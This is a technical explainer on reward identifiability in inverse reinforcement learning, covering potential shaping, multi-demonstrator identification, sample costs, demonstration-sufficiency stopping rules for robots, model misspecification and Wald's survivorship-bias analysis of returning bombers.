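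Even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly in every state, many rewards still fit it. More demonstrations in the same environment cannot narrow down the rewards, because they show only the policy.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as requiring that, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy earns no more than following the policy throughout. Each such comparison is a linear inequality that the reward must satisfy.

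In an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", suppose the demonstrator always moves to state 2 and stays there. If the reward depends only on the state, the inequalities that make this policy optimal reduce to R(2) ≥ R(1). The rewards (0, 1), (0, 100) and (5, 5) all satisfy this condition.

The last of these is constant. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrator in any environment, and a learner can exclude it only by assumption. The first two differ in scale. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, never changes the optimal behaviour in any environment. They compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

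A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state s, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps in the future count γ^t as much as an immediate one. After discounting, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Over a long run, the total reward therefore changes by −Φ(start) whatever the demonstrator does, so its preferences between actions stay the same.

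### A formula for every reward that fits

A demonstrator that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. One that acts partly at random can reveal more, provided that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study *entropy-regularised* demonstrators, which earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. A number λ sets the size of the bonus. Such a demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

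π(a|s) = exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s))/λ).

Here v(s) is the total that the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards, including bonuses, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that the action may lead to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The learner knows the policy, and we can suppose it also knows the transitions, γ and λ, but it does not know v. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of v, a demonstrator with the resulting reward would follow exactly the observed policy, and its expected totals would be exactly v.

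With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S||A| numbers, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state.

For an example, return to the two states and let the demonstrator toss a fair coin in both. Set λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, so the formula gives these rewards for two choices of v:

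| State | Action | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −0.69 | −0.69 + 10 − 9 = 0.31 |
| 1 | switch | −0.69 | −0.69 + 10 − 0 = 9.31 |
| 2 | stay | −0.69 | −0.69 + 0 − 0 = −0.69 |
| 2 | switch | −0.69 | −0.69 + 0 − 9 = −9.69 |

Under both rewards, the demonstrator chooses between staying and switching with equal probability. The first reward gives it no reason to prefer either action. The second gives a large positive value for leaving state 1 and a large negative one for going back, but the two actions are still equally good in each state once later rewards are counted. In state 1, staying earns 0.31 now and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, while switching earns 9.31 now and nothing later. In state 2, staying is worth −0.69, and switching is worth −9.69 + 9 = −0.69.

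The two rewards differ by potential shaping. Compared with the first reward, the second adds 1 for staying in state 1, 10 for leaving it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −9 for returning to state 1. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays there collects an extra 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that leaves at once and never returns also collects an extra 10. An agent that keeps alternating collects an extra 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 − 6.56 + 6.56 − …, which again adds up to 10.

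The equality depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0, the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward. With the first reward, it still chooses each action with equal probability. With the second, the better action is worth 9 more in each state, so the demonstrator takes it about 8,100 times as often as the other (e⁹ to 1). It leaves state 1 almost at once and then stays in state 2. A learner that inferred the wrong reward would therefore predict the action probabilities perfectly at γ = 0.9 but be badly wrong about a more impatient demonstrator.

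### Changing the conditions

Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can help the learner identify the reward they share. Cao and colleagues prove that two such demonstrators are generally enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, and that two sufficiently different environments can also be enough. The learner has to know both discount factors and be right that the reward is the same.

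Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run on the transition tables, for two or more demonstrators. When two demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is whether the states can be given numbers, not all equal, such that from each state the expected number at the next step is the same for every action. If they can't, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. This is true of the two-state example, because "stay" and "switch" lead to different states, whose numbers would have to be equal.

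In many real environments, demonstrations cannot identify the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. A demonstrator that loves sunshine gets the same bonus for sunny days whatever it chooses, so the bonus never affects its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward in environments with such a variable. They cite customer demand and stock prices as examples from other research. For many purposes this matters little, since predicting the demonstrator's choices doesn't require knowing a preference that cannot affect them. The missing preference would matter if the learner later advised someone on where to live.

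A deadline can help identify the reward in the same way as a second discount factor. No steps follow the last one, so the demonstrator acts there as if γ were 0. Cao and colleagues show that the demonstrator's changing behaviour can identify its reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same at every step and the learner knows any extra reward given at the end. In the two-state example, runs of two steps are enough. The learner can infer how the two actions compare within each state from the last choice, and then how the states compare with each other from the first. If the reward function may change from step to step, the ambiguity returns.

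Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. They describe an agent that takes the shortest path to square x from anywhere in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. The learner can find out which by watching the agent in a maze with new walls. In one such maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows roughly how the two values compare.

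If the learner can set the transitions however it likes, it can measure the reward of every state in two stages:

1. It pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The choice shows which one the demonstrator prefers. Further rounds among the winners find the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. It adjusts α, halving the range each time, until the two options are about equally attractive. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is then 1 − α.

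Each environment tests all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The learner has to see the demonstrator's choice in every state of each environment, so one environment can take more than one run. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state.

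Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10 and five squares have a reward of 1. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. For several mazes, they propose choosing each new maze so that even its least informative outcome rules out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. They prove that this strategy rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy while needing only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

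### How many runs it takes

With finite data, the learner's estimate of log π has some error. If the learner knows the transitions, the formula of Cao and colleagues implies that, for any fixed v, the error in the reward is λ times the error in log π. One estimate of the policy is therefore enough to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, which takes no more runs than estimating a single member.

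The logarithm makes rare actions expensive. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the error. After n visits to a state, the observed share of an action is within

ε = √(log(2/0.05)/(2n))

of its true probability with at least 95% confidence. The error in the logarithm is then at most ε/(α − ε), where α is a lower limit on the true probability. For λ = 1 and an action that the demonstrator takes half the time, an error of at most 0.1 in the reward requires 893 visits. For an action it takes 1% of the time, the figure is 2.2 million. The bound is loose for rare actions, and an ordinary normal approximation gives about 380 and 38,000. That is still a hundredfold increase. The learner measures how bad an action is by how seldom the demonstrator takes it, so it has to wait for the demonstrator to take it many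 times.

These figures are for one action in one state. With 25 states and five actions, getting all 125 entries right at once takes about 2.3 times as many visits to each state, by the same bound. If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, the term γE[v(s′)] adds more error, which can be large when v varies a lot between states.

Shehab and colleagues tested how many runs their method needs on a harder problem, in which the reward changes during the run. Their simulated demonstrator moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps, and its reward changed five times. The method looks for the reward with the fewest changes that still fits the data. Averaged over ten rewards, it found 1.1 changes from 200,000 runs and 3.5 from a million. It located all five correctly only with 8 million. Behaviour can differ at each step, so the policy has 25 × 50 = 1,250 combinations of square and step, each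 with five action probabilities. Even 8 million runs provide an average of only 320,000 visits to each combination. With less data, the estimates were uncertain enough that a reward with fewer changes still fit them.

Choosing one reward from the set requires data from different conditions, and the number of demonstrations needed depends on how different those conditions are. Suppose the learner in the two-state example can watch a second demonstrator to find out which of the two rewards is right. This demonstrator chooses evenly between the actions for every γ under the first reward, but under the second it takes the action that leads to state 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(10γ − 9)).

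| Second demonstrator's γ | Chance of choosing state 2 under the second reward | Choices needed to tell the rewards apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73% | 45 |
| 0.89 | 52.5% | 4,300 |
| 0.9 | 50% | no number is enough |

The last column uses the same calculation as for the cart's coin, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 identify the reward in principle, as 0.9 and 0.8 do, but they take almost a hundred times as many observations. A learner that assigns a probability to each candidate reward can use what it has seen to decide when to stop watching. If the second demonstrator also had γ = 0.9, however, those probabilities would never change.

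### When the ambiguity does no harm

A learner often needs a reward only to compute a policy, and then any reward that leads to the right policy will do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from a given source of data, and the changes that make no difference to the reward's intended use. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every change on the first list is also on the second.

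Unlimited runs from an entropy-regularised demonstrator are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the learner observed them. They leave open potential shaping, the rewards of moves that cannot occur in a run, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, but none of these affects which policies are optimal there. The same holds for an optimal demonstrator that sometimes takes every optimal action. This condition excludes a constant reward, because a demonstrator with that reward would sometimes take every available action. Without the condition, the learner might settle on a constant reward and conclude that any policy is as good as the demonstrator's.

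How a reward is divided among an action's outcomes matters when the environment changes. When the hospital cart goes ahead from the dock, it reaches the hall 49 times in 50 and meets the shut fire door once in 50. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 0 for the hall and 50 for the door. No behaviour in this building can distinguish the two rewards. In a building where the door is shut half the time, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 25, so a cart with the second reward might go out of its way to meet shut doors.

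Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general if rewards may depend on where an action leads. Wherever the transitions in the new environment differ from the old ones, a reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still have any average in the new one. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. If the designers know that the reward depends only on the state and the action, the ambiguity about how it is divided among outcomes disappears, but potential shaping remains. The earlier example with γ = 0 shows that shaping alone can cause trouble when the discount factor changes.

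Other kinds of data leave less ambiguity about the reward. Developers often show people two recorded pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. Suppose people's choices are partly random, but they are more likely to choose the better piece the larger its advantage. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between pieces of any length, determine the reward of every possible move. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because always choosing a reward of 2 over a reward of 1 shows only which is larger. If λ is 1, choosing the larger reward 73% of the time also shows that the gap is 1. Inferring the size of the gap requires knowing exactly how people make mistakes, which developers rarely know.

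### Demonstrators of known quality

Most demonstrators are not optimal, and their mistakes may not follow a convenient formula. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead assume a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

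In a problem with a single choice between A and B, rewards are scaled to add up to 1. The demonstrator picks A 90% of the time, and someone declares that its shortfall is at most 0.1. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the shortfall is exactly 0.1, so this reward is feasible. Swapping the two values raises the shortfall to 0.9, which exceeds the limit. The feasible rewards are those that give A at least 0.44. Some of them still favour B by up to 0.11, so even a perfectly known policy and a correct limit do not establish that A is better.

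Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator covered and its declared limit is low enough. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 state-action pairs and the new one spends 30% of its time on others, a limit below 0.3/20 = 0.015 is sufficient. The set can also become accurate when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over its limit. This requires varied demonstrators and limits that are not much higher than their true shortfalls.

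The limits have to be correct as well as tight. If someone had declared a shortfall of at most 0.05 in the example, the set would have excluded every reward that gives A more than 0.75. If A's true reward were 1, the set would exclude it no matter how many demonstrations were added. The limits have to come from a source other than the demonstrator's behaviour, because the same actions can be a poor attempt at one goal or a perfect attempt at another.

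### Telling goals from mistakes

Every result so far assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, noisy in a known way, or within a known distance of optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer about the reward without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward together with a *planner*, the process that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and error. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

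Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy. Ignoring its coin toss, the hospital cart's policy has at least these explanations:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| For reaching the ward | takes the best actions for its reward |
| For staying away from the ward | takes the worst actions for its reward |
| None | follows a fixed rule whatever the reward |
| For each action that agrees with the fixed rule | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

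Watching the cart in more buildings helps with the earlier kinds of ambiguity, but not with this one. A cart that is good at reaching the ward takes the same route in every new building as one that is bad at avoiding it. The fixed rule in the last two explanations can include an instruction for every building, so new buildings don't rule it out either.

A robot meant to help can do badly because a reward and its negative both fit the behaviour it has seen. For any policy the robot might follow, the regrets under these two rewards add up to the full gap in return between the best and worst policies. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half the gap or more, and the robot cannot rule out that the corresponding reward is the true one.

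Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this preference does not solve the problem:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
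2. The last two explanations in the table consist of the policy and a few extra instructions. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, also takes only a few instructions. Any sensible explanation thus has an opposite that is about equally simple.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the simplest ones.

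The first three steps hold for any programming language in which these basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that a reasonable account of a person has to include the details of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of their preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of questions. No one has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases, despite a very long search.

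These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but the fourth step requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If people do act on goals through a biased planning process, the shortest way to describe their behaviour might be to describe those goals and that process. The fixed-rule explanations would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where a bare list of all events can stand in for laws and starting conditions, but most scientists would not give up the laws for that reason.

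The comparison with physics is limited because predicting every human action doesn't reveal which actions were mistakes, and a helper needs to know this to do better than copy the person. In physics, predicting every event, including the results of experiments no one has carried out, achieves most of what the field aims for. The shortest description of a brain also may not divide into a goal and a planner.

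Step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs need not make an explanation longer, since a program that looks for the lowest number can be as short as one that looks for the highest, and a penalty is as easy to write down as a reward. Even a small difference would matter, because in the usual formal version of the preference for shorter explanations, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits would make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less probable. Which version is shorter may depend on the programming language.

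Another reply is to use what people say as well as what they do. People say what they want and admit to mistakes, and a learner could require its explanation to fit those statements. However, making a statement is also an action, so to treat "I meant to turn left" as evidence of a goal, the learner has to assume that people usually know their goals and try to tell the truth about them. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the observations.

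Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind and call them *normative*. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. We don't yet know how few a learner needs. Assuming that planners do not systematically choose the worst option would rule out the sign-reversed explanation for the cart, but not the one in which the cart is rewarded for each action it takes, because the cart makes no mistakes under that explanation.

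Assuming too much is also risky. Suppose a driver takes the longer of two roads 73% of the time out of habit, although she would rather arrive early. A learner that treats her as entropy-regularised with λ = 1 will infer that the longer road is worth 1 more to her than the shorter one. Observing more trips will make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate.

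## A robot that decides when it has seen enough demonstrations

People who teach a robot by demonstration often can't tell when to stop, because a learned policy or reward is hard to inspect. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) have the robot stop asking for demonstrations once it is confident that its policy is good enough. This confidence depends on assumptions about which features the demonstrator cares about and how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Those assumptions avoid most of the ambiguities described in the previous section.

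### The stopping rule

The robot knows how actions change the state but not the reward. It works as follows:

1. It assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the floor is wet. It scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1.
2. It assumes that the demonstrator is *noisily rational* and takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and then acting optimally. If β is 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and the larger β is, the fewer mistakes it makes.
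3. After each demonstration, it draws many rewards at random, in proportion to how probable they are given the demonstrations so far.
4. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward and computes that policy's regret under each reward it has drawn.
5. It stops if a high percentile of these regrets, usually the 95th, is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

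The third step is *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot starts with a probability for every set of weights and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrated action under those weights. Suppose β is 2 and the demonstrator can cross a wet floor or walk around it. Under one candidate reward, the detour is worth 1 more than the direct route, and under another it is worth 1 less. The demonstrator would take the detour 88% of the time under the first candidate and 12% under the second. One detour therefore multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by 7.4, and three detours multiply them by about 400.

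Trinh and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for each reward rather than against the demonstrator's policy. They divide this regret by the gap between what the best policy and a random one earn. If the best policy earns 10, a random one earns 2 and the robot's earns 9.2, the normalised regret is 0.8/8, or 10%. Without this division, doubling every reward would double the regret even though the behaviour was the same.

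### A percentile from 100 draws

Suppose the robot draws 100 rewards and sorts the regrets from smallest to largest. The 95th value is an estimate of the 95th percentile, but it may be too low by chance. The 99th value is safer, because it falls below the true percentile only if at most one of the 100 draws lies above that percentile. Each draw does so with probability 5%, so the chance of this is

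0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 3.7%.

The 99th value is therefore an upper bound with about 96% confidence, while the 98th gives only 88%. If the 95th value is 0.08 and the 99th is 0.13, a robot with a threshold of 0.1 has to ask for another demonstration. With 1,000 draws, the 962nd value is enough, so the bound is closer to the estimate. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, which is only approximately true of Trinh and colleagues' sampling method.

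More draws make the percentile more precise, but only another demonstration adds information about the demonstrator and can change which rewards are probable.

The robot checks its bound after every demonstration. Repeated checking invalidates ordinary statistical tests, but it does less harm here because the 95% is a probability given the demonstrations so far. If true rewards were distributed as the robot initially assumed and demonstrators behaved as modelled, regret would be within the threshold in at least 95% of the cases where the robot stopped, apart from sampling error.

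### Tests in simulation and with people

Trinh and colleagues first tested the bound on simulated 5 × 5 grids whose squares had four kinds of feature. Each demonstration showed the best action in a single square, not a whole run. The bound was high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero within five or six. In almost all the grids it was at or above the true regret, as it should be.

The researchers then compared their rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts all of them. The tests used grids, a driving task, a moon landing and a task where a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. In the last two, the states are continuous and each demonstration is a whole run.

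In the grids and the driving task, the regret rule almost always stopped at the right time, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule with held-back data. Waiting for an unchanged policy took even fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same because several demonstrations in a row repeat the same information. In the two continuous tasks, the regret rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the rule with held-back data in either kind of task.

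The robot could still need demonstrations in most states of a small environment before it stopped. Trinh and colleagues also tested a variant that stops when the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by a set margin. With this variant, the robot needed demonstrations in about 67% of the states in the grids and the driving task, and about six runs in the continuous tasks. They report similar numbers for the main stopping rule.

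Eleven people then taught the robot in the first two tasks without knowing which rule it was using. The regret threshold was 30%.

| | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Grid: rating of the policy (1–5) | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: rating of the policy (1–5) | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

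The reductions in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task. Even so, the regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, where the states were random. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people chose more informative states.

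### Choosing what to demonstrate

A demonstration is most informative when the alternatives are nearly as good. Suppose a demonstrator that makes no mistakes walks across 9 dry squares to avoid a wet one. The penalty for a wet square must be at least 9 times the penalty for a dry one. If the same demonstrator crosses a wet square where the detour would take 11 dry squares, the penalty is at most 11 times as large. These two demonstrations narrow the ratio to between 9 and 11, whereas any number of short walks over dry floor would not narrow it.

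In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) describe a program they wrote to pick the starting points for demonstrations. Each demonstration rules out some weights, and the program picks the starting point whose demonstration leaves the smallest volume of possible weights. In two navigation tasks, the program needed one demonstration, while random starting points took about 16 times as many to reach similar performance. In two tasks with a choice of destinations, random starting points took about eight times as many demonstrations as the program.

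People don't reliably find these starting points. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 people for the most informative paths, and five chose an optimal set. Of another 40 who were also told what makes a path informative, 17 did. Trinh and colleagues' suspicion is therefore plausible, but human teachers may still be far from optimal.

Remaining volume is also an unreliable sign that teaching is complete. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, the weights must make them exactly equal. Infinitely many weights may still do so, but together they have zero volume, like a flat sheet. The method in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) instead lists every constraint that the full policy places on the weights, removes the redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the run that covers the most constraints not yet covered. On 9 × 9 grids with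 eight features, it used about 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then chose wrongly in 0.7% of states. The most careful version of the volume method stopped at about eight pairs, and the learner chose wrongly in 19% of states.

A teacher can use these methods only because it already knows the reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets a robot that doesn't know the reward ask for a demonstration where its own policy might be losing the most reward. With this rule, Trinh and colleagues' robot needed about 13% fewer states than with random demonstrations. In Brown and Niekum's test on 10 × 10 grids, the rule came close to the teacher's choices.

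A robot can learn poorly if it requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method in a grid with a "jail" square that no action could leave. Every action in the jail was equally good, so the demonstrator's choice there was always unpredictable, and the method kept requesting demonstrations there and learned nothing.

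### Why so few demonstrations are enough

The assumptions rule out most candidate rewards before the first demonstration. In the 5 × 5 grid, a reward that could differ in every square would have 25 unknown numbers. A reward based on four features has only four weights, and fixing their scale leaves three free numbers. A demonstration on one wet square also gives information about every other wet square.

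Without the features, the robot would usually have far more to learn. Six demonstrations with four possible actions each have at most 4^6 = 4,096 different outcomes, so they cannot separate more than 4,096 candidate rewards with certainty. If each of the 25 squares could have just two possible rewards, there would be 2^25, or about 33.6 million, candidates. This count overstates what the robot must learn, because many rewards lead to equally good policies and it doesn't have to identify the exact one.

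The model of the demonstrator also reduces the number of demonstrations the Bayesian rule needs, because it treats each action as evidence about the actions not taken. Older guarantees don't use this evidence. They are based on estimates of how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and they bound the loss for the least favourable weights, however improbable those weights are. Trinh and colleagues calculate that one such guarantee needs 1,624,056 demonstrations for a regret of 10%, and a quarter as many for 20%. It needs more than the Bayesian rule partly because it is a stronger guarantee, which limits the loss relative to the demonstrator without assuming how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

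Bajgar and colleagues require the probability that regret exceeds a limit ε to be at most δ, a condition much like that of Trinh and colleagues. In one experiment, every square of a 10 × 10 grid had its own random reward, and the robot asked about one square at a time. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it met the condition by the 50th question. This problem is harder than the 5 × 5 grid in several ways, so the missing feature list does not explain all of the increase.

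They also prove that a robot using their method will meet the condition after a finite number of questions on average. The robot starts with limited uncertainty, and until it meets the condition, some question can be expected to reduce that uncertainty by at least a minimum amount. Their bound on the number of questions is far too loose to help in planning how many demonstrations to collect. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, it gives about 1.5 trillion for the same ε and δ.

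### When the assumptions are wrong

The robot's 95% confidence applies only to the rewards it considers. Suppose a hospital robot considers only rewards based on a route's length and whether the floor is wet, but the demonstrator also avoids patients' rooms. If no demonstration starts near a patient's room, all of the demonstrations fit a preference for short, dry routes. The robot's policy has almost no regret under any reward it draws, so it stops with 95% confidence that its regret is at most 10%. But its policy takes a shortcut through a patient's room. If the best policy earns 9 under the demonstrator's true reward, a random one earns 1 and the robot's earns 5, the true regret is 50%. More demonstrations from the same places would make the robot more confident without changing its regret.

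A demonstration that goes around the room would not necessarily correct the mistake. None of the robot's candidates explains the detour, but their probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the robot favours whichever candidate makes the detour least improbable. That might be one that exaggerates the penalty for crossing a wet patch on the direct route. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with a robot arm whose model included the distance to the table but not whether a mug was upright. When a person corrected the mug's angle, the arm changed how much importance it gave to the distance to the table and began to move erratically.

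To address this, Bobu and colleagues estimate β along with the weights. If a demonstration looks almost random under every candidate, the estimate of β is low and the robot learns little from it. A robot that also used the stopping rule would tend to keep asking for demonstrations instead of becoming falsely confident. This check cannot help if no demonstration involves the missing feature. They also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if the features on its list can explain most single demonstrations.

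A wrong value of β can invalidate the confidence statement even when the feature list is complete. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) simulated a demonstrator that acted at random 20% of the time. Bounds computed with β between about 1 and 10 were nearly always correct, but with β = 50 they were often below the true loss. In the wet-floor example, one detour at β = 50 would favour the first candidate by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so a single mistake could make the robot almost certain of the wrong reward. Trinh and colleagues found their rule fairly robust to mistakes, with false stops below 5% until about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude more generally that very mild errors in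 the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Mistakes can also affect one feature more than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In the paper's model, each feature has its own β, and only the product of β and the weight affects behaviour. If β is zero for the laptop, any weight fits equally well. A robot that assumes the same β for all features will take the variation as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

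Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the demonstrator were attending to them, and asks for demonstrations that take those features into account. In a study with 12 people, requests that named the neglected feature raised the learned policy's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Requests without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The effect is small. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to decide which pairs of behaviours to ask people to compare. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so a robot using either one can't ask about patients' rooms unless someone has put them on the list.

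## Learning only from runs that succeeded

So far we have assumed that runs are recorded regardless of how they end. In practice, failed runs are often missing, because they may leave no trace or someone may discard them. The remaining runs then reflect both the demonstrator's choices and the selection, an effect called *survivorship bias*. Collecting more runs selected in the same way does not separate the two.

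### Bombers that returned

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem in about 1943 for the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that advised the US military. He wanted to estimate how likely a hit was to bring down a bomber, and which parts of the plane were most vulnerable, but he had data on where planes had been hit only for those that returned. His memoranda were later published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

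In one of his invented examples, 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Suppose a plane survives each hit with probability q, regardless of earlier hits. If 68 planes return with one hit, then about 68/q planes must have taken one. For two hits the number is 29/q², and so on. (Wald counts hits as if the enemy fired dummy bullets, so that a fatal hit doesn't end the count.) He also assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, which means that 400 − 240 = 160 planes took at least one hit:

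68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85. So roughly 80 planes took a single hit, and 12 of them never came back.

Wald assumes that shots land on each part of the plane in proportion to its surface area. He then compares this expected distribution of hits with the actual distribution on the returning planes.

| Part | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
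|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

For the engines, the chance of surviving a hit is (0.193/0.269) × 0.85 = 0.61. The returning planes have twice as many hits on the fuselage as on the engines, so someone who only counted holes would armour the fuselage. W. Allen Wallis, who also worked in the group, later recalled that the military was inclined to do this. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, points out that the memoranda contain no advice to armour the engines, although in the popular version of the story Wald told the generals to do so. Wallis's account does support the statistical part of the story.

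Wald shows that data from the surviving planes alone cannot determine both where shots land and how deadly they are. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. He therefore needs outside information about where shots land, and suggests getting it from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. His estimates of how deadly hits are depend heavily on this information. If only 19% of shots hit the engines, the same holes would imply that an engine hit is no more dangerous than an average one.

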